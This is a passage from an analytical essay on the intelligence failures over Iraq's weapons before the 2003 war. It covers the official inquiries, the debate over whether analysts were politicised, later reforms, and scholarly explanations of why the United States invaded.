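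Kamel defected to Jordan a few weeks later. Not knowing what he would reveal, Iraq handed over a mass of hidden documents. Kamel told UN officials that he had ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons, which was true. In 2003, Powell cited the defection as the event that forced Iraq to admit making VX, but left out Kamel's statement about the destruction order. Powell later said he had not known about that statement.

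The CIA's review, completed in 2006, concluded that Iraq did change course in 1995. Time quotes its finding that "clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency" only seemed to confirm that Iraq could hide things. As early as October 1991, the agency's analysts wrote that Iraq was obstructing inspectors more to "preserve future options" than from fear of revealing past misdeeds. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this reading was sensible at the time but finds that nobody seriously reconsidered it. Iraqi officials did have misdeeds to hide, including testing biological weapons on political prisoners, and they talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials.

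Washington gave Iraq little reason to be frank. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, made clear that the United States would not support lifting the sanctions even if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Reid Pauly argues in *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025) that the central problem was that the United States could not assure Iraq it would escape punishment if it complied. On that view, Iraq's leaders acted fairly rationally. The two explanations are compatible, since confessing is most dangerous for a government that expects no reward for it.

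Saddam also had less control than outsiders assumed. When he ordered full cooperation before the war, some officials did not obey, and the head of Iraq's monitoring agency spent hours pleading with his own staff. Some scientists had hidden weapons documents in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. An inspector who dug up such papers would naturally assume that Saddam had ordered them hidden.

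Iraq's attempts to look innocent made things worse. Early in 2002 the regime considered publishing its old weapons declarations in newspapers to rebut the American charges. Officials objected that this would expose former suppliers, break non-proliferation rules and reveal details of Iraq's missiles. None objected that it would expose a current weapons programme, because Iraq had none. When the inspectors came back, Iraqi staff were told never to mention nerve gas in any communication, in case someone took it as evidence of a violation. In February 2003 Powell played the Council a recording of an officer ordering the words "nerve agents" removed from wireless instructions, and presented it as proof of concealment.

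Braut-Hegghammer doubts that Iraq could have done much more in those last months. Blix, though, complained that the steps Iraq took from mid-January might have produced results if it had taken them earlier. His complaint is fair about the interviews and the missing records. But however hard Iraq tried, it could not have recovered an exact count of the weapons that Iraqis had burned, blown up and poured into the ground twelve years before.

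### How far better analysis could have got

By March 2003 the inspections had made it possible to say quite different things about different weapons. A nuclear programme needs large plants, rare materials and hundreds of specialists, while a stock of germs could fit in a garage. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that analysts started at odds of 9 to 1 that each existed, and that three months of free inspections had a 95 per cent chance of detecting the first but only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the second. Finding nothing should then have changed the odds to

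nuclear: 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 to 1, a probability of about 31 per cent;

biological: 9 × 0.50 = 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82 per cent.

The numbers are guesses, but the gap between them does not depend much on the guesses. Careful analysts could have told Bush before the invasion that Iraq probably had no active nuclear programme. The nuclear claim was the most frightening part of the case for war, and the one on which the inspectors had the best evidence.

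Analysts could have got as far as admitting how little they knew about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. The Carnegie Endowment points out that they had not tracked how far the stocks left over from 1991 would have decayed, which they could have done without new sources. They could also have tested the idea that Iraq had changed. The CIA's review, as quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), found that analysts "did not spend adequate time examining the premise" that Iraq's behaviour was different by the end of 1995. If they had, they would have had two explanations for the same evasive conduct and little basis for choosing between them.

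A spy close to Saddam might not have settled whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he told them that Iraq had none, so an informant among them could have honestly reported that it did.

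## The inquiries, and whether analysts erred or were pressed

David Kay told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were all wrong", but who had gone wrong, and why, remained unsettled. The Senate Intelligence Committee had been examining the intelligence agencies' work since June 2003. In the first week of February 2004 Tony Blair and George W. Bush each appointed an inquiry, and a second Senate report and a full British investigation followed years later. The investigators largely agreed about the errors. They found it harder to deal with politicisation, the bending of intelligence judgments, openly or subtly, toward what policymakers want, partly because several of them had no authority to examine the policymakers.

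| Inquiry | Subject | Access | Policymakers' use of intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, 2004 | How US agencies collected and judged intelligence | About 45,000 pages, but no presidential daily briefs | Postponed to a second phase |
| Butler review, 2004 | How Britain gathered, assessed and used intelligence | Secret assessments and agents' reports | Could judge the public dossier, but not the reasons for war |
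| Silberman–Robb commission, 2005 | Why US agencies were wrong | Agency files, including daily brief articles on Iraq's weapons | Outside its authority |
| Senate committee, 2008 | Whether officials' statements matched the intelligence | Finished intelligence reports | Compared words with reports, without judging motives |
| Chilcot inquiry, 2016 | British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009 | Cabinet papers and Blair's notes to Bush | Free to judge |

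### Mandates and verdicts

In July 2004 the Senate committee's nine Republicans and eight Democrats unanimously endorsed a report finding that most of the main judgments in the October 2002 estimate were overstated or went beyond the underlying evidence. They blamed "group think", which the Iraq Inquiry later summarised as a presumption so strong that the agencies did not use their own procedures for challenging it.

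The members could agree partly because they had put off the hardest subject. In February 2004 they split their work in two and left officials' public statements for the second phase. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the committee's senior Democrat, complained about this in a statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004). The chairman, Pat Roberts, called the second phase a top priority, but Crail describes how it stalled over its scope and access to documents and officials. Voters in the 2004 presidential election therefore had the committee's account of the agencies' mistakes but not of the officials' conduct. In November 2005 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, forced the Senate into a closed session to get the second phase moving.

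The WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, never had a second phase. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) explains that the commissioners "were not authorized" to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence. They interviewed policymakers only to learn how the agencies had reached their judgments and passed them on. The Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* notes that some critics thought this omission was bound to reduce the value of the conclusions.

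The commissioners found that the agencies should have come much closer to the truth and been more open about what they did not know. They also found that no analyst had changed a judgment under political pressure, but they could not investigate how officials had decided which intelligence to publish and which to keep secret.

Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, led a five-member committee whose remit included the dossier on Iraq's weapons that Blair's government had published in September 2002. The Liberal Democrats refused to take part because they thought the committee's terms too narrow. The Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004) reprints Butler's statement of his findings. He found that the drafters had left out warnings about thin evidence from the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's agreed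 assessments. By publishing the dossier in the Joint Intelligence Committee's name, the government had placed more weight on the intelligence "than it could bear". Butler found no deliberate distortion and called the decision to publish the dossier in that way a collective mistake.

He also reported that Britain had moved away from containment early in 2002 without any new intelligence about Iraq. Officials knew in March that their evidence was too weak to persuade the Security Council. This finding attracted less attention than his criticism of the dossier, but it is better evidence of how the policy began.

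Sir John Chilcot, who had sat on Butler's committee, began his own inquiry in 2009. It was the only one of the five free to examine the decision for war. Presenting his report on 6 July 2016, Chilcot said that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that judgments about the threat "were presented with a certainty that was not justified". He found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, but he thought the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair that its intelligence had not established the claims about Iraq's weapons "beyond doubt", the phrase Blair used in the dossier's foreword.

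No American inquiry had a mandate as broad as Chilcot's. Investigators who could examine only the agencies unsurprisingly blamed them, while Chilcot criticised both ministers and intelligence chiefs. He too found no sign that anyone had invented the evidence, so the American investigators probably did not miss a fabrication because of their limited powers. But those limits left the public use of the intelligence largely unexamined until 2008.

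### Which public claims the intelligence supported

The second phase of the Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry ended with *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008). The committee concentrated on five speeches: Dick Cheney's in August 2002, Colin Powell's to the UN, and three by Bush, to the UN General Assembly, in Cincinnati, and at the State of the Union in January 2003. It compared them with hundreds of finished intelligence reports from before the invasion.

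| Officials' claim | What the committee found |
|---|---|
| Iraq had chemical and biological weapons | Generally supported |
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Supported, but officials left out the agencies' disagreement |
| Iraq was producing chemical weapons (statements before the October estimate) | Officials left out the agencies' doubts about whether production was under way |
| Iraq had underground weapons plants that conventional air strikes could not destroy | Unsupported |
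| Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, or Iraq had given al-Qaeda weapons training | Unsupported |
| Mohamed Atta had met an Iraqi officer in Prague | The agencies had not confirmed it |
| Saddam was prepared to give WMD to terrorists for attacks on the United States | Contradicted |
| Statements about conditions in Iraq after an invasion | Officials left out the agencies' concerns and uncertainty |

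Both sides could quote these findings. The central claim about weapons was false, but officials had not made it up. Rockefeller, by then the chairman, insisted that this was no vindication. In *Prewar Iraq Intelligence* (Rockefeller, 2008), the record of his Senate speech, he objected that the administration had declassified only what helped its case.

The finding on weapons training is harsh on Bush and Powell. DIA analysts had distrusted the source of the training claim, but George Tenet had repeated the claim to the Senate. A president could reasonably think that intelligence supported a claim his own intelligence chief was making.

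In other ways the committee was lenient. Crail notes that it did not compare the speeches with the UN inspectors' findings. An official's claim in March 2003 that Iraq had a nuclear programme could therefore count as supported by the October estimate, even though Mohamed ElBaradei had just reported finding no sign of one. The committee also did not ask why officials had made unsupported statements.

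The committee approved the report by 10 votes to 5. Four Republicans objected that the majority had left out similar statements by Democrats, and that officials had not been given a chance to reply. The first complaint is politically fair, since many Democrats had said much the same about Iraq's weapons, but it does not affect whether the president's claims matched the intelligence he had. The second is more serious, because officials might have pointed to reports or briefings that the committee had missed.

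### Jervis, Pillar and Rovner

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had studied earlier intelligence failures for the CIA, gives the best defence of the analysts in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He argues that their judgments were wrong but largely reasonable. Saddam had built weapons of mass destruction, used them and lied about them, and he was enduring ruinous sanctions that he could apparently have ended by disclosing what he had. In 2002 it would have seemed far-fetched that he had disarmed and was failing to prove it. Better methods would have made the analysts less confident, but Jervis doubts that they would have changed the answer. He criticises the official inquiries for assuming that a wrong conclusion must come from bad procedure. But the Senate Intelligence Committee had acknowledged in 2004 that an analyst can do "meticulous and skillful analysis and be completely wrong",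 though it found little such work on Iraq.

Paul Pillar was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005 and coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on Iraq. In a 2006 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that the administration had decided on war for other reasons and used intelligence to sell the decision. On his account, the quality of the estimate mattered much less than the inquiries supposed. Pillar recalled that no policymaker asked him for an assessment of Iraq's future until a year after the invasion. He had started two such assessments on his own initiative, and in them the agencies warned in January 2003 that occupied Iraq could become violently divided.

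Pillar also described how pressure can work without orders. Analysts cannot examine everything, and he compared choosing what to examine to deciding which rocks in a field to turn over. If officials keep asking about the same few rocks, analysts will find more under those and less under the others, so the reports as a whole will be lopsided even if each one is honest.

Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, argues in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders press intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face serious opposition at home. They then need the authority of secret intelligence to win the argument, and a cautious estimate is of little use for that. He applies the theory to Iraq in *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. He distinguishes direct politicisation, which means bullying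 analysts for the desired answer, from the indirect kind, in which officials signal what they want and what they will reward. He finds the indirect kind in Washington and London from the summer of 2002.

### Testing the three explanations

No analyst told investigators of being ordered to change a judgment about Iraq's weapons. The Senate committee's staff looked into rumours that this had happened. One rumour came from a former Pentagon desk officer, who said a senior DIA analyst had refused an official's demand to alter a briefing on Iraq. The analyst told the staff that the official had objected to his use of the word "assassinations" about the Israeli army. The desk officer had never worked on Iraq and had no direct knowledge of any pressure. The committee also examined Cheney's visits to the CIA and found that the analysts who briefed him had not felt pressed to change their views.

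This is strong evidence against direct politicisation, but much weaker evidence against the indirect kind. Few professionals would tell an investigator that they had adjusted their views to please a superior, and some might not know that they had. Rockefeller and two other Democrats wrote in 2004 that the CIA's ombudsman for politicisation had described the administration's "hammering" on Iraq as harder than any he had seen in 32 years. But he too found that no analyst had changed a judgment because of it.

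Analysts who worked on Iraq's weapons told the WMD Commission that their managers rewarded work that fitted the consensus and discouraged work that did not. But in an April 2004 survey, 17 per cent of analysts in the CIA's weapons centre said that managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 per cent of all CIA analysts. If the White House had created this problem over Iraq, the weapons centre's figure should have been higher than the agency's.

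The inquiries also defined pressure differently. The commissioners thought it proper for policymakers to keep questioning analysts, even if they disliked the answers or wanted support for a policy. They advised Bush to press the agencies harder, "sometimes to the point of discomfort". Rovner counts repeated questioning as a possible signal of what officials want, so he could see pressure in a meeting that the commissioners would call diligent oversight. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether officials questioned welcome findings as hard as unwelcome ones, and on Iraq they seldom did.

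Jervis relies heavily on the fact that foreign intelligence services held similar beliefs. French and German intelligence suspected that Iraq had kept banned weapons even though their governments opposed the war, and American pressure cannot easily explain that. But the services shared some bad sources, including Curveball, and differed in how sure they were. Hans Blix recalled that in January 2003 the French president, Jacques Chirac, doubted that Iraq had such weapons and said that intelligence services sometimes "intoxicate each other". The agreement among services helps to explain why American analysts were suspicious, but it is a weaker explanation for the confidence expressed in their estimate.

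Jervis's claim about better methods is persuasive for chemical and biological weapons, where no American agency dissented, but less so for the nuclear programme. The State Department's analysts had the same evidence as their colleagues and declined to conclude that a nuclear programme existed. Better analysis could have changed their colleagues' answer, at least to "we do not know".

His most useful comparison is between the weapons estimate and the CIA's judgment on al-Qaeda. Officials pressed hardest for evidence of an alliance between Saddam and bin Laden, but the agency's analysts mostly resisted. If pressure alone could produce a false estimate, it should have produced one about the alliance first. The likeliest reason it did not is that the analysts doubted the alliance but already believed Iraq had the weapons, so pressure may work best on people who partly agree.

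The timing also weakens Rovner's account. He writes that analysts were candid about the limits of their knowledge until mid-2002, but the CIA was already making firm claims about the aluminium tubes and biological weapons in 2001. The WMD Commission concluded that most of the basic errors had reached policymakers well before the October 2002 estimate. Rovner's account fits chemical weapons better. Earlier estimates had put Iraq's stockpile at no more than 100 tonnes, and the October estimate raised the upper limit to 500 based on the size of Iraq's arsenal before the 1991 war.

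Two analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center later complained that the estimate's drafters had deliberately left out their view that the stockpile was still between 10 and 100 tonnes. The commissioners rejected the charge. The centre had asked for only slightly softer wording and had never recorded a dissent, though it had several chances to do so.

Pillar's account is most convincing on the third fact, that officials spoke with more certainty than the agencies expressed in their papers. Cheney said there was "no doubt" about Iraq's weapons weeks before the agencies wrote the estimate. Jervis does not really try to explain this, since his subject is the analysts. Rovner suggests a motive, which is that Cheney was answering critics and needed to win over a doubtful public.

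Some of the false certainty had more mundane causes. Pillar oversaw the public white paper. The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (2008) cites its early drafting as evidence that the agencies gave in to pressure sooner than previously reported. In May 2002 Pillar told a drafter to avoid "we" because he did not know whose name would be on the cover. He told the Senate staff that dropping "we judge" and "we assess" was a matter of style, and that readers would understand "key judgments" to be judgments. But drafters had expressed doubt without "we" in a 1998 paper, using words such as "probably". Someone also added "against the U.S. Homeland" to the white paper's passage on how Iraq might use biological weapons, a phrase missing from the matching passage in the classified estimate. Pillar later said he regretted his part in the white paper. His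 case suggests how an official who disliked the sales campaign could help it through an editing decision.

Rovner's best evidence is the failure to revise either country's estimates in early 2003, which also surprised Butler. Rovner blames the embarrassment of correcting published claims, and Jervis accepts that politics probably played a part. Rovner also cites Tyler Drumheller, who had trouble interesting his CIA colleagues in reports from Naji Sabri, Iraq's foreign minister and a French recruit, who reportedly said that Iraq had no mobile biological laboratories. One of Drumheller's subordinates was told that the issue was no longer intelligence but "regime change". But Sabri's reports would not have corrected the whole estimate, since Tenet said in a 2004 speech that a source, widely identified as Sabri, had also reported that Iraq was stockpiling chemical weapons.

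The evidence suggests that analysts came to believe in the weapons mostly through honest error. Policy had more influence on how strongly they and their superiors stated that belief, and on their failure to reconsider it. Pillar is probably right that a more careful estimate would not have stopped Bush, who was preparing for war before the agencies wrote theirs. It might still have changed votes in Congress.

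### The reforms

In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. It created a Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to oversee all the intelligence agencies, a job the CIA's director had held until then. It also required the new director to set up a process for alternative analysis, which means testing a judgment against other explanations, and to appoint someone to hear analysts' complaints of politicisation. The Silberman–Robb commission added 74 recommendations, and Bush accepted 69. Officials had warned the commissioners that the agencies had "an almost perfect record" of resisting outside advice.

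Many of the changes to analysis addressed particular mistakes over Iraq. An agency that supplies a human source for a National Intelligence Estimate must now check that source's reliability before the estimate comes out. This should catch another source like Curveball, or at least a fabrication notice that has been forgotten. A 2007 directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources to readers. Thomas Fingar, who came from the State Department bureau that had dissented on the nuclear programme, took charge of the estimates in 2005. Under him, dissents appeared in the main text beside the judgments they disputed.

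Another directive, first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets common standards for all analysis. Analysts must separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgments. In the 2015 version, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. Analysts must also keep likelihood apart from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. Under these rules, the 2002 estimate could still have called it very likely that Iraq had chemical weapons. But it would have had to add, in a separate sentence, that confidence in this judgment was low because the judgment rested mainly on old records and pictures of trucks.

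### Whether the reforms work

The clearest early success was the November 2007 estimate on Iran. Two years earlier the agencies had said with high confidence that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. After reviewing their sources and obtaining new intelligence, they concluded that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. The finding was unwelcome to a White House trying to increase pressure on Tehran. Critics objected, with some reason, that the opening sentence misled readers, because only a footnote explained that the "program" excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment. In 2015 the IAEA also concluded that Iran's coordinated effort had ended by 2003, though some work continued later. So the estimate was roughly right, but one case is not enough to tell whether the new rules or the new intelligence made the difference.

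Controlled evidence is scarce. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at separating what would happen from what would not, and tended to be less confident than their record justified. This is encouraging for the use of numerical probabilities, which those analysts used, but most of the forecasts were about events with a clear outcome. It is harder to check whether a secret weapons programme exists, and analysts may wait years to learn if they were right.

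Formal techniques have a weaker record. In the "analysis of competing hypotheses", an analyst lists the rival explanations and scores each piece of evidence against all of them, looking for evidence that would rule each one out. It seems well suited to preventing mistakes like those over Iraq. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel tested it in 2019 by randomly assigning 50 intelligence analysts to use either the technique or their usual methods. Analysts trained in the technique skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias towards a favoured explanation was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent.

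None of these methods protects an analyst whose superior dislikes the answer. In March 2025 President Donald Trump invoked a wartime law to deport Venezuelans, claiming Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, in the United States. The National Intelligence Council concluded in a memo of 7 April that the government was probably not doing so. *The New York Times* later published emails in which Joe Kent, an aide to DNI Tulsi Gabbard, had asked for "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. The analysts kept their conclusion. In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting head and his deputy. Her office said she was removing politicisation from the agencies.

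The investigators of the Iraq estimate never found a written request of this kind. The analysts' refusal suggests that they still held to the standards in April 2025, but the dismissals gave their colleagues a reason to hesitate before refusing again. That August Gabbard announced plans to cut her office, which oversees the analytic standards, by more than 40 per cent. The same month the Pentagon removed the head of the DIA, whose analysts had concluded in June that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Officials cited a loss of confidence and did not publicly link the removal to that assessment.

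The standards have also become a weapon in political disputes. In mid-2025 the CIA published a review of the agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The reviewers criticised the assessment's rushed schedule and one statement of high confidence, but did not reject its overall conclusion. In February 2026 the CIA said it was withdrawing or revising 19 reports from the previous decade because they fell short of its standards. Some of these criticisms may be sound, since rushing and overconfidence were real faults in 2002 as well. But an agency can use the same rules to discredit work that a new administration dislikes. Most of what analysts wrote in 2026 is still secret, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether analysts have started to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

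## Whether the attacks caused the war

The inquiries explained how officials came to make false claims about Iraq's weapons, but most could not ask why the Bush administration wanted the war. Historians and political scientists have tried to answer that, and much of their debate is about how far the 9/11 attacks caused the war. This involves asking both whether the United States would have invaded Iraq without the attacks and whether it would have invaded after them if nobody in office had already wanted Saddam Hussein gone.

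Few scholars think the United States would have invaded Iraq without the attacks. In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a survey of twenty years of scholarship, Stieb calls that "virtually inconceivable". Pollack agrees, but adds that the rationale for invading was in place before the attacks. The record of early 2001 supports them. Paul O'Neill, Bush's first treasury secretary, remembered officials at the new government's first security meetings as intent on acting against Saddam. But other officials, interviewed by Mazarr in *The Iraq War and Agenda Setting*, described a looser discussion with no near-term plan to attack. Washington had also had an earlier opportunity to invade when inspections broke down in 1998, but Clinton responded with four days of bombing. We can only guess whether a later crisis would have led to an invasion.

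Scholars disagree more about the second question. Stieb sorts them into two schools. The security school holds that officials invaded mainly because they feared Iraq's weapons and its links with terrorists. The hegemony school holds that they invaded mainly to preserve American dominance, and that the attacks gave them the opportunity.

### How the attacks changed minds in Washington

Michael Mazarr, who taught at the National War College, applies Kingdon's idea of a policy window to the Iraq war. He argues that during the 1990s Paul Wolfowitz, Richard Perle and their allies formed a policy community, Kingdon's term for specialists who develop proposals on one subject. They met Iraqi exiles, held conferences, wrote articles and lobbied Congress. They also shared the view that Saddam was the main cause of the Middle East's troubles. They already had a policy to offer when the attacks opened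 a window.

Mazarr's best evidence is how quickly officials proposed action against Iraq. On 13 September 2001, Douglas Feith sent a classified fax to an Army headquarters in Atlanta, giving planners 72 hours to work out how to seize Iraq's southern oil fields. The idea came from Iraqi exiles' old plan for an insurgency, and nothing investigators had learned about the hijackers pointed to southern Iraq.

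But planners dropped the exiles' plan once Central Command was fully involved, and Bush carried out a different one. Wolfowitz and his allies had a goal ready, and arguments for it, but no workable way to achieve it. Kingdon's model is also better at explaining how an issue reaches a president than why the president says yes. Mazarr accepts that the model alone cannot explain the decision.

Tunç (2005), in *What Was It All About After All?*, concentrates on the people who changed their minds. Before the attacks, the advocates of military action had failed to persuade Bush, Dick Cheney or Condoleezza Rice. Rice had written in January 2000 that Saddam could not use weapons of mass destruction without bringing "national obliteration" on Iraq, and that there was no need to panic. The advocates were then warning of a danger to Israel and to American troops in the Gulf. After the attacks, they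 argued that Saddam was irrational enough to give such weapons to al-Qaeda, which made him a danger to American cities. Tunç points out that they needed no new evidence about Iraq to make this argument.

Whether Cheney was one of the converts is debatable. Mazarr notes that Cheney asked for a serious briefing on Iraq even before the inauguration. But in the days after the attacks he was still saying that Saddam was "bottled up", which suggests he had not yet settled on war.

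Melvyn Leffler's general explanation also depends on this change of mind. He sums it up as fear, power and hubris: officials feared another attack, had the military strength to act on that fear, and were too confident that they could use that strength well. Rice wrote in her memoir that she could not have forgiven herself if there had been another attack. Leffler gives little weight to democracy or oil as motives. But in his essay for the History News Network, he adds that officials wanted to stop Saddam from using his weapons to limit American power in the Middle East. That brings him closer to the hegemony school than Stieb's labels suggest.

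*Misapplied Lessons?* (2002), published before the invasion, gives a psychological reason why the fear spread to Iraq. People often judge a new danger by analogy with a recent one, especially if it was shocking. After the attacks, Americans found it easier to imagine an unprovoked attack by Saddam and to accept a preventive war.

The conduct of the invasion is the hardest thing to square with Leffler's explanation. Record observes that the Pentagon's planners showed little interest in securing suspected weapons sites. Looters ransacked the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, which was thought to hold almost two tons of partially enriched uranium. If officials' main fear was nuclear material reaching terrorists, guarding the centre should have been among the army's first tasks. Hubris may partly explain the failure to do so, since Donald Rumsfeld wanted a small force and did not expect such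 disorder.

### Removing a threat or making an example

Ahsan Butt argues in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (2019) that the war was "performative", meaning that its purpose was to impress onlookers. A dominant power is safer if others think it hopeless to challenge it. The attacks damaged that belief, and in his view only a victory in war could restore it. He compares the war to a fight that a prison inmate starts over nothing to earn a reputation. A victory in Afghanistan would not have been enough, because the country was very weak and invading it was plain retaliation.

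Some of Butt's evidence comes from private papers. On 18 September 2001 Feith warned Rumsfeld that a limited attack might look like weakness. On 30 September Rumsfeld proposed to Bush that the United States aim for new regimes in Afghanistan and "another key State (or two)" that supported terrorism. Aaron Friedberg, who advised Cheney, later spoke of a "demonstration effect" that would "reestablish deterrence".

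These papers are good evidence that senior officials wanted to make an example of someone. They do not show why it had to be Iraq, since Rumsfeld left open which country would be second. They also fit the security school, because Rumsfeld's stated aim was to make governments stop supporting terrorists. Most of the papers come from the Pentagon, while Bush put off dealing with Iraq in September and did not ask Rumsfeld to update the war plan until 21 November. Butt goes beyond the documents when he says war was inevitable by November 2001.

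In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro say they think the weapons were the real motive. In their mathematical model, one state may be building a powerful weapon and another must decide whether to attack first. The threat of attack deters the first state from starting if the second can see everything it does. Otherwise, the first may be tempted to build the weapon in secret, and the second may attack on suspicion alone.

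A much simpler calculation conveys the idea. Let *q* be the chance that the enemy will get the weapon unnoticed, *L* the harm if it does, and *C* the cost of a war to prevent it. War looks worthwhile if *q* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

*q* > *C* / *L*.

According to the political scientist David Lake, whom Butt quotes, the administration expected the war to cost about 50 billion dollars. Suppose that before the attacks officials put the harm from a nuclear-armed Saddam at 500 billion dollars, and that afterwards, imagining a bomb in an American city, they put it at 5 trillion. These two figures are invented. The chance needed to justify war would then fall from

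50 / 500 = 10 per cent

to

50 / 5,000 = 1 per cent.

This is roughly Cheney's one per cent rule, which Debs and Monteiro cite in *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), an online debate with Lake. The attacks provided no evidence about Iraq's weapons, but they could still make a small suspicion seem enough to act on. Debs and Monteiro add that the attacks shook officials' trust that the intelligence agencies would notice a threat in time, which would also raise *q*.

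The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of the war. At 800 billion dollars, closer to what Congress eventually spent, the threshold after the attacks would have been 16 per cent. Before them, even certainty that Iraq was arming would not have justified an invasion. Lake objected in the debate that officials counted the cost of removing Saddam but not of governing Iraq afterwards. He also doubted that they felt much uncertainty, since nearly all of them were sure Iraq was developing such weapons. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not certain Saddam was arming but could not rule it out.

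The inspections are a good test of this disagreement, because a government worried about what it cannot see should value them highly. In August 2002 the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, Carl Ford, told Colin Powell that every reasonable effort to use inspectors had to come first. Butt points out that the case for war should have weakened the following winter as inspectors found nothing, yet the administration became more determined. It also rejected Iraqi offers, made through intermediaries, to let thousands of troops or FBI agents search the country, though it had reason to doubt them.

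Debs and Monteiro reply that the inspections were inconclusive, though they concede that the administration demanded exceptionally strong proof that Iraq had no weapons. Their reply is reasonable for biological weapons but weak for a nuclear programme, on which their argument mainly depends.

Butt's alternative has problems too. He argues that the decision to invade distorted the intelligence, but the CIA's mistake about the aluminium tubes came before that decision. He also admits that the weapons motive is hard to rule out.

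### Whether a President Gore would have invaded

Frank Harvey, a political scientist at Dalhousie University, argued in a paper that Al Gore would also have invaded Iraq if he had won the 2000 election (Dalhousie University, 2009). If Harvey is right, the war did not require Bush's neoconservative advisers.

In *Summary and implications*, the closing chapter of his book, Harvey (2012) lists personal, domestic and international factors that would very likely have influenced Gore in 2002 and 2003. Gore had been one of the hawks on Iraq in Clinton's government. He would have received much the same intelligence as Bush and faced the same frightened public. Harvey also emphasises momentum. A president who wanted inspectors back would have had to threaten force, and then send troops to make the threat believable. If Saddam still seemed to be cheating, bringing the troops home would have been humiliating.

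Butt disagrees with much of Harvey's account, but he also thinks Gore might well have gone to war, because belief in American primacy was common to both parties.

The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues in Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, that Democrats who went along with Bush's campaign against Iraq would not necessarily have started one themselves. She adds that presidents have different ideas about how to fight. One who thought a war in Iraq would require rebuilding the country might have judged it too difficult, while one who expected a quick overthrow might have gone ahead.

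Saunders's argument is stronger. Harvey is probably right that Gore would have confronted Saddam over inspections, perhaps with bombing, as Clinton had done. But momentum cannot explain the initial push for war, which in 2001 came from people Gore would not have appointed. Gore's September 2002 speech against the war is also evidence against Harvey, though not proof, since Gore was out of office and could speak freely.

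Mazarr suggests a smaller change to history that is easier to assess. Dan Coats, a former senator, might have become secretary of defense instead of Rumsfeld. Mazarr thinks that with Coats and Richard Armitage running the Pentagon, Bush might have received "starkly different advice" after the attacks. Armitage had signed the 1998 letter calling for Saddam's removal, yet he became Powell's deputy and close ally. So not everyone who had supported regime change was pressing for an invasion in September 2001.

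### Why Iraq, and why 2003

The five explanations differ in what they say about timing, target and justification.

| Explanation | Why after the attacks | Why Iraq | Role of the weapons argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazarr | A policy window opened | Its advocates had worked on Iraq for years | It joined an old goal to a new problem |
| Leffler | Officials feared another attack | Iraq seemed to combine hostility, weapons and terrorism | Sincere motive |
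| Butt | The United States had lost standing | Iraq was defiant, weak and disliked | Mostly a pretext |
| Debs and Monteiro | Officials could tolerate less risk | They suspected a hidden programme and expected a cheap war | Sincere motive |
| Harvey | Any president would have faced similar pressure | The dispute over inspections was unfinished | A belief both parties held |

Stieb notes that critics of the security school ask why a government worried about weapons did not target North Korea, which had a more advanced nuclear programme, or why one worried about terrorism did not target Iran, which supported it more actively. Much of the answer is that war with either country would have done more damage. North Korea could have bombarded South Korea with conventional weapons. Debs and Monteiro add that a North Korean bomb would have changed less, because the United States had few military options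 there anyway. Iran could also have done more damage than Iraq, whose army had lost one war to the United States and never recovered.

Iraq was also easier to accuse. Tunç quotes Rice as saying Iraq's weapons were the only argument with "legs", because the UN had already passed at least a dozen resolutions about them. The UN had made no comparable demands of Iran or North Korea.

Both schools can use Iraq's weakness to support their argument. Butt takes it as evidence that Iraq was no serious threat, while Debs and Monteiro see it as a reason to attack before Iraq grew stronger. Officials may have thought both, since a weak enemy is tempting to attack whatever the motive.

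None of the five explanations shows why the invasion happened in 2003 in particular. The attacks explain why Washington became willing to consider an invasion. The date depended more on the war in Afghanistan, the time needed to plan and move an army, and the generals' preference for fighting in the cooler months.

### Pretext and sincere fear

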